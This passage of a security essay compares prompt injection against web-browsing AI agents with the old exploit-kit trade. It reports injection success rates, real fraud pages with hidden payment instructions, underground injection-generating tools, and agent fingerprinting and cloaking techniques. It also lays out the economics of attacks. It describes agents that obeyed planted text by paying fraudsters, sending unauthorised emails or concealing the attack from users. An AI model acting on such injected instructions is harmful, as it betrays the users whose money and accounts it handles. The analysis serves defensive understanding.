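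The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

### How often the planted text worked

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed the injections they had found. They chose 100 different injections, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats. They read all 5,200 answers.

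| Format given to the model | Followed the injection | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three small models followed injections most often when reading plain text, in 8 percent of trials (about 24 of 300). Larger models followed 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the injections in that format. According to the researchers, a model reading HTML can see that a sentence is hidden from human readers, which makes it look suspicious, while plain text mixes the sentence in with everything else.

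According to the paper, the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. This can explain only a little of the difference, since leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate from 1.1 percent to about 1.4 percent, still far below 3.9 percent.

Some models may never have received the injection. Only the full response includes headers, and converting a page to plain text normally removes hidden comments too. If many of the 100 injections were in headers or hidden comments, the plain-text rate understates how often a model obeys an injection it reads.

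The two closed models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their trials and followed it in 0.6 percent. But in six of the 5,200 trials, a model identified the injection and still obeyed it, in one case by switching to German.

These trials measured whether text on a page could change a model's summary. Making a model answer in German is a nuisance, but it steals nothing. None of the models could click, send or buy anything. A browsing agent that can do these things might be easier or harder to influence, depending on its instructions and safeguards.

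### Adaptive attacks on browsing agents

The injections in those trials were fixed text, not tailored to the model reading it. An adaptive attacker watches how a particular system responds and rewrites the text until it works. AI companies test their models against people or programs that do this, and some publish the results in a system card, a document describing the tests of a new model.

Most of the detailed figures are for Anthropic's Claude models. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 was unusual in giving separate results for each kind of use, such as coding and browsing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by Gray Swan, a security firm that supplies attacks for such tests.

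| Model | Test | Injection success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Browser, attack program with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0%, or 1.4% with safeguards | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
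| Opus 4.8, mid-2026 | Browser, professional attackers, 129 environments | About 31% before safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

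1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent, so some targets were much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate, which they did not do with the exploit kits that Allodi and colleagues tested.

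In the July 2026 browser results, nobody succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. This is a big improvement on Opus 4.8, against which professional attackers had succeeded about 31 percent of the time. Safeguards may explain some of the difference, because the 31 percent was measured without them, while The Decoder describes the new result as applying to Anthropic's own software. On Gray Swan's general test, the success rate fell by less than two thirds.

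Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent would meet. They aren't, and a new technique could do better than anything the testers tried. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

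Results from different system cards are hard to compare. In the coding test for Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. For the newer Opus 4.8, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03 percent of single coding attempts, or 2.09 percent with safeguards. I think it's more likely that the test had become harder than that the newer model was worse at resisting attacks.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells the agents, but it published the unfavorable ones, 31 and 78.6 percent, which makes the better ones easier to believe. These figures apply only to Claude. In Gray Swan's tests in late 2025, attacks on models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92 percent of the time.

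### Fraud pages and shared templates

Three security companies have published examples that look more like crime than most of what Google found. All three sell protection against such pages and say so in their articles.

Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam advert for "military glasses" found by December 2025. The page contained 24 hidden injections telling an AI ad reviewer to approve the advert. The scammers disguised them in many ways, including invisible text, other languages and encoded instructions, presumably hoping that at least one would get through. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real review system.

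Unit 42's March 2026 article lists 12 more cases. Some were meant to make an agent spend money, including $45 for running shoes and $5,000 to a PayPal account. Others were meant to produce a favourable verdict on a job candidate or the word "cabbage" five million times. Across all of Unit 42's data, 28.6 percent of injections were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2 percent to destroy data and 6.2 percent to make an unauthorised transaction. Unit 42 doesn't give the total, so the number of pages behind each percentage is unknown.

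Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026) describes ten pages that Forcepoint found, including one with the same $5,000 request. Sewani took the exact amount and the step-by-step directions as signs of a serious attack. They may be, but an exact amount is easy to write, and a joke could include the same details.

A few of his other examples do look like jokes or games. One page contains a request for a poem about corn, and another contains a request for repeated mentions of cows. Sewani classes a third as an attempt to steal an API key (a password that programs use), but it also includes an instruction to the AI not to reveal "the flag". Contestants in hacking competitions search for hidden text called a flag, so the page may have been a puzzle that its author didn't want AI to solve.

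Because some sites share wording, Sewani concludes that the attackers have organised tools. It is at least as likely that they copied the phrases, which appear in many articles and social media jokes. Another page he reports tells AI systems to send users to the site and then to stop. Khodayari and colleagues found a similar template on 359 pages of one host, quite possibly the site Sewani found, so a template that appears on many pages can have a single author.

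Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, provides better evidence of organisation. It found ten code repositories under one GitHub account, each linking to a website with injections for AI agents. One of these websites is the running-shoe site that Unit 42 had reported four months earlier, so adding up the companies' cases would count at least one of them twice.

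Zscaler closely examined one of these sites, which was disguised as the documentation for a Python programming library. The site's owner had filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it. In hidden text and in the page's machine-readable description, the owner claimed that a $3 licence would fix an error message. An agent that paid, either by card or with about 0.0012 ether (a cryptocurrency), would receive a fake licence key. The page offered human visitors the same deal.

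Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit but no real money, and ran it with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15 percent of the models, but it isn't an injection success rate, because the four might not pay every time and people don't use all 26 equally. The test is still closer to an actual theft than the summary trials, because it used a real fraud page and an agent that could act on it.

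A separate site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for AI systems to rank it as the official address. None of the 26 models classified it as official when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 classified the fake one as official when it appeared alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the fake site was the only page provided.

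### Tools for sale and confirmed losses

By July 2026, criminals were advertising software that writes prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools on closed forums that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month, compared with the $500 that Blackhole's author charged for a rented server.

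One tool wrote instructions in white text on a white background. Another produced meeting invitations that appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted them. If an AI assistant summarised the meeting, it would read an instruction to upload data to the attacker and delete the evidence. Sellers were also planning to use malvertising. Proofpoint shows an advert whose image description contains an instruction for an agent to look for passwords in the user's files.

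An advert for a tool doesn't show that the tool works or has buyers. Proofpoint calls the methods "still experimental" and doubts that an AI system would read the text in one of the PDF files as its author intended. It doesn't say how many sellers or customers there are. It also says that most reports of prompt injection so far have come from research and speculation rather than actual attacks. It guesses that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

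*Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email*, an article by the security company Darktrace, reported in May 2026 that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims. Many victims might never notice an attack, though, especially if their agent had wasted $3 on a licence that seemed to fix a real problem.

Secondhand accounts can also report attempted attacks as actual losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the two campaigns Zscaler found had caused financial losses. Zscaler reported no losses. The only payments it saw agents make were in its own test, with no real money. The cryptocurrency address on the fake documentation page had received some payments, but they were larger than the price listed on the page, and Zscaler thought they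 might have come from earlier attacks.

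## Which parts of the exploit-kit trade could recur with AI agents

Some parts of the exploit-kit trade now exist for attacks on web-reading agents, but nobody is known to have combined them into anything like Blackhole.

| Part of the trade | State for AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reusable attack | Emerging: one injection can work on many models, but not reliably |
| Identification of the visitor | Exists |
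| Supply of traffic | Emerging: agents' visits are growing fast, but nobody is known to sell them |
| Feedback to the attacker | Emerging: attackers can test on their own copy of an agent |
| Rented tools | Emerging: on sale, with little evidence that they work |
| Way to make money | Mostly missing: fraud pages exist, but no confirmed income |

### Injections that work on several models

The equivalent of a Java exploit that worked in several browsers would be a piece of text that hijacks models from different companies.

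In a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attempt succeeded if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ran from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same pattern with older models. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5 percent of the time on average. An attacker would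 therefore do best to develop an injection against the model that is hardest to attack and then use it on all of them.

The closest thing to a kit's exploit was one contestant's template, which presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

These results come from only forty-four attacks, and contestants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Contestants could also see the agent's conversation before writing the attack, which the owner of a web page normally can't.

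Cheaper ways of developing attacks have done worse. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that injections tuned automatically on smaller open models did not transfer to GPT-5. *QueryIPI* (2025) tested planted tool descriptions on coding agents and got an average success rate of 26 percent across three models. One of its attacks, which depended on how GitHub's Copilot arranges its prompt, failed when the researchers changed the underlying model. So an attacker probably can't do all the work privately on a free model and has to test at some point on a commercial one, where the company running it may notice.

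### Odds instead of software versions

When a kit could read a visitor's Java version, the version was a good guide to whether an exploit would succeed. Prompt injections are less predictable. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed.

Updating Java protected users from every exploit for the old bugs, but using the newest agent only lowers the chance of a hijack, so people with up-to-date agents are still at risk. If each hostile page had an independent 1 percent chance of hijacking an agent, an agent that read 69 of them would have about an even chance of being hijacked at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the number of pages could be far higher for a well-defended agent.

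An exploit kit could hide its exploits from visitors they wouldn't work on by turning those visitors away. But even an attacker who knows exactly which AI model is visiting has to show it the injection to find out whether it works, and most of these attempts will fail where the model's provider can see them.

### Recognising an agent

Recognising the visitor is the part of the exploit-kit trade that carries over best to AI agents. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on a set of websites between January and May 2026. The study's software combined network, encryption and browser details, and identified the visitor correctly 99.3 percent of the time. ChatGPT Agent was especially easy to spot because it identifies itself in its requests and always reported the same screen size. Some agents have a stealth mode, but it often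 made them more conspicuous because the altered details were inconsistent with each other. The human visits came from the researchers' own machines, so accuracy would probably be lower among the public's much more varied computers.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students. Browser details worked less well here, because an agent running in someone's own browser can look just like that browser. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated the agents from the students, and from one another, almost perfectly. Some agents paste whole blocks of text, and some click a button without first moving the mouse to it. Nuclear Pack waited for a mouse movement to check that its visitor was a person, and a hostile site could use the same signal to pick out agents. However, the site would have to wait until the agent started using the page, and many agents only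 read.

An attacker who can recognise agents can show them a different page from the one people see, a practice called cloaking. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a test site that gave people ordinary programming documentation but gave agents a page requiring them to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack worked on the coding tool Cursor with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He doesn't say how many times he ran it, so the test shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed.

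In Zychlinski's design, the site shows a harmless page to any visitor it can't identify, so an attacker who misses an agent loses only that visit. Search-engine crawlers also get the harmless page, so searches of archived pages could miss cloaked sites even if there were many of them.

AI search services may complicate this. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that they rewrite the pages they fetch and can reuse them for later answers, like a shared cache, so one successful visit might carry an injection to several users. But the attacker could not choose a page for each of those users, or even count them.

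### The supply of agents

*Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026), a summary of data from the security company HUMAN, reports that traffic from agents rose by 7,851 percent in 2025, or about 80-fold. The starting point was very low. Agent traffic is also concentrated in a few products. HUMAN's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) put Perplexity's Comet at 40.7 percent of agent traffic in August 2026, Anthropic's Chrome extension at 22 percent and ChatGPT Agent at 19.8 percent. An attacker who could reliably hijack those three would cover more than four fifths of the agent traffic HUMAN saw. HUMAN's data cover only its customers' sites, which mainly belong to shops, media companies and travel firms.

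Agents' share of all web visits is much harder to estimate. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but most of that isn't agents acting for users. In June 2026, 52 percent of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify were for collecting AI training data, and training crawlers don't carry users' money or passwords that an attacker could steal.

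Cloudflare found that AI bots other than Google's main crawler made 4.2 percent of requests for web pages in 2025. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* gives HUMAN's estimate that training crawlers made up 67.5 percent of AI-driven traffic that year. If the same split applied to Cloudflare's requests, the remaining AI bots, including agents, made about 1.4 percent of requests, which is a rough ceiling on agents' share. That ceiling could be too low, because Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested.

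There are no public reports of anyone selling visits by AI agents the way Traffbiz sold visits by people. An attacker can instead attract agents through search, as the owner of the fake Python documentation that Zscaler found did, or pay for adverts on pages that agents read.

### Feedback and rented tools

An attacker could write injections that make a hijacked agent contact the attacker's server, which would provide some of the information that a kit's panel did. Some website owners already do something similar to catch bots. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections on 18 hosts that told AI systems to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal themselves. Counting the replies would give an owner a crude version of the panel, but it wouldn't show why an injection failed. An agent that sends nothing may have refused the instruction, or its software may have removed the text before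 the model read it.

Testing at home is probably more useful to attackers, since anyone can subscribe to the same agent as the victims and rewrite an injection until it works. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. Kit operators could use underground services to check their pages against antivirus products, presumably without the antivirus companies seeing them, but someone who tests on a commercial agent sends every draft to its maker.

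The injection generators that Proofpoint saw for sale from about $150 a month do much less than Blackhole did. They produce the hidden text, but they don't appear to detect agents, choose between injections or count the results. Adding those functions wouldn't take much skill, judging by how sloppy most exploit kits were, but injections that keep working are scarce.

### What one hijack would cost

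Let t be the price of a thousand visits, a the share of visitors that are agents, and h the share of those agents that an injection hijacks. The traffic cost of one hijack is then

C = t/(1000 × a × h)

This is the first term of the earlier formula for the cost of an infection, with a × h in place of s. If 1 percent of visitors are agents and the attacker hijacks 1 percent of those, a thousand visits costing $1.60 produce a tenth of a hijack, so each hijack costs $16. Both rates are assumptions. Exploit-kit customers who infected 10 percent of their visitors paid about $0.016 per infection at the same traffic price, a thousandth as much.

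| Share of visitors that are agents | 0.1% of agents hijacked | 1% of agents hijacked | 10% of agents hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $160 | $16 | $1.60 |
| 10% | $16 | $1.60 | $0.16 |
| 100% | $1.60 | $0.16 | $0.016 |

In the bottom row, the attacker reaches only agents. At a 1 percent hijack rate, the cost per hijack drops from $16 to $0.16, assuming that agents' visits cost the same as people's. The $1.60 price dates from 2012, and a higher price today would raise every figure in the table in proportion. The fixed cost per hijack also falls by a factor of 100. A $150 tool adds $15 to each of the ten hijacks from 100,000 ordinary visits a month, but only $0.15 to each of the thousand hijacks from 100,000 agent visits.

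Whether a hijack is worth $16 depends on what the agent can do. Stealing a company's API key could easily repay that amount. The fake licence on the Python page was priced at $3, so an attacker who bought ordinary traffic for it would lose money even if every hijacked agent paid. If the traffic consisted only of agents, the attacker would profit if more than about 5 percent of hijacks ended in a payment. Nobody has measured that share. HUMAN Security found that 2.1 percent of agents' activity was on checkout and payment pages, but this figure measures page visits, not how many agents have permission to pay.

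Attackers might also not need to buy traffic. Those who used hacked sites to send people to fake installers and support scams already had visitors, about 1 percent of whom might now be agents. They could use cloaking to keep sending people to the scams while showing agents an injection. The extra cost per hijack would be close to zero, so even a very low success rate might be profitable. A mass trade seems more likely to begin this way than as a business built only on agents.

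### The patch gap for hosted models

Java users often took months to install a patch. The models behind most commercial agents run on the provider's own computers, so the provider can replace a model for everyone at once.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such an update to Atlas, the AI browser it had launched two months earlier. OpenAI trained a separate model to invent injections. The model could test each draft in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft. In one case, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the new attacks and released the retrained version to all Atlas users.

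*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central system of rules about which tools Gemini may use, in what order, and which links it may handle. Engineers can change these rules quickly to block a new attack, without retraining a model. However, some of the fixes match patterns of text, so they resemble the antivirus signatures that kit developers evaded by changing how they disguised their code.

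Central updating installs a fix with little delay, but it doesn't shorten the time between the first attack and the fix. Until the fix is ready, an injection could work against every user of a product, including the careful ones. Neither company says how long its fixes usually take.

Some patch gap also remains. People who run open models on their own computers have to update them themselves, and developers can keep using an older hosted model after a better one comes out. Models of both kinds made payments in Zscaler's test. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, 45 percent of the collected attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because contestants had developed some of the attacks on the older one and none on the newer. Still, a developer who hadn't switched was probably much easier to attack.

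Parts of an agent can also have ordinary bugs. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the security firm Manifold found that any other browser extension could start one of nine built-in tasks in Anthropic's Chrome extension by faking a mouse click. As with Java, the fix for such a bug has to reach each user's machine, although browsers now usually update extensions automatically.

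### Why no update closes the class

Oracle could fix each Java bug completely, but prompt injection doesn't depend on a single coding mistake. The model receives the user's request together with the page's text, and no known method reliably keeps it from treating that text as instructions.

The providers acknowledge this. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish writes that it isn't a technical problem that a company can solve and then move on from. Brave, which makes a competing browser, warns that all AI-powered browsers are vulnerable (Fortune, 2025). The admissions from OpenAI and Google are credible because both companies have a commercial reason to claim better protection, but the admissions also prepare customers for future failures.

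A provider can make attacks unprofitable without eliminating the whole class of vulnerabilities. Cutting the hijack rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes each hijack ten times as expensive. Exploit kits declined in a similar way, as each exploit worked on fewer people and for less time. Claude Opus 5's perfect score in the browser test suggests that the best agents may already be too expensive to attack in bulk, if real attackers do no better than the testers.

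### What providers can see

Oracle couldn't see the computers on which kits were attacking Java, and antivirus companies saw only their own customers' computers. The provider of a hosted agent is much better placed to see attacks, because an injection works only if the provider's model reads it. A site that hides its hostile page from crawlers by showing it only to agents still exposes the page to the provider of any agent it attacks.

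OpenAI says it looks for attacks across all its users and uses what it finds to train its models. It also has records of its models' reasoning that it doesn't show to outsiders, so it can see why an attack nearly worked, while the attacker sees only that the attack failed.

A provider may not recognise an injection even when it sees one, though. It handles a huge number of pages, and the fake Python licence would look much like a real purchase. Users may not notice either. In the competition, attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and in roughly half of those its final answer also met the contest's standard for hiding the attack. The published rate of 8.5 percent counts the other half as failures, but a thief who needs only one payment might not mind if the victim finds out afterward.

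### Access and approvals

A successful exploit usually let the attacker run any program on the victim's computer and sell that access several times. A hijacked agent can do only what its user and provider allow, and the attacker's control often ends with the task. Unless the injection gets into the agent's long-term memory or makes the agent install malware, the attacker has nothing to sell to a pay-per-install broker.

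OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless a task requires them. Its agents should also ask before they buy something or send an email. Such limits work even when the model has been fooled, but people can remove them. Manifold rated the bug in Anthropic's extension as high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on a mode called "Act without asking". Confirmations are also much less useful if people approve them without reading.

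Limiting an agent's access is the nearest equivalent to blocking Java by default. An agent has to read web pages, but the text on them needn't be able to trigger a payment. Zychlinski suggests splitting an agent into two models. One, with few powers, would read the page and pass only structured data to the other, which would make the plans. An injection could still corrupt the data, for example by inserting a false price, but changing the task would be harder.

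Coding agents are a worrying exception because they are built to run commands and often have access to secret keys. An attacker who got one to install malware would have an infected computer, which criminals already know how to sell.

### Will the attacks become an industry?

Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron says many of his colleagues believe large-scale attacks are "only a matter of time" (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). The case for this is fairly strong because providers don't expect to eliminate prompt injection, a few products account for most agent traffic, and attackers can make many cheap attempts. Criminals could also copy OpenAI's approach and use AI to write the attacks, though they wouldn't have access to the agent's reasoning. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* describes six types of attack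 through web content, so attackers would still have other methods if direct commands to ignore earlier instructions were blocked.

The lack of confirmed victims so far is only weak evidence against this view, because the first exploit kits appeared 11 years after browser plugins, and agents that can spend money have been widely available for much less time. The number of people who let agents into their accounts may still be growing. HUMAN Security saw account pages rise from 6.4 to 7.1 percent of agents' activity between July and August 2026.

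The opposite view is that central defences, or easier attacks on people, will keep the trade small. Proofpoint itself says that criminals still prefer to deceive people because it works. The work-averse attacker model gives a reason to expect this to continue. Almost everyone who uses an agent also has an email address and can fall for a fake invoice, so an injection adds few new victims. Attackers left exploit kits for email and support scams when kits became less profitable, and they would need a good reason to return to an equally technical method.

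In the next year or two, the second view seems more likely to hold for ordinary shopping and research agents from the big providers. Attackers' incentives would change if many people let agents pay without asking, or if email filters and careful users made deception much less profitable. Even without those changes, attackers may target coding agents, where a hijack is worth more, or outdated and self-hosted models, where the defences are weaker.
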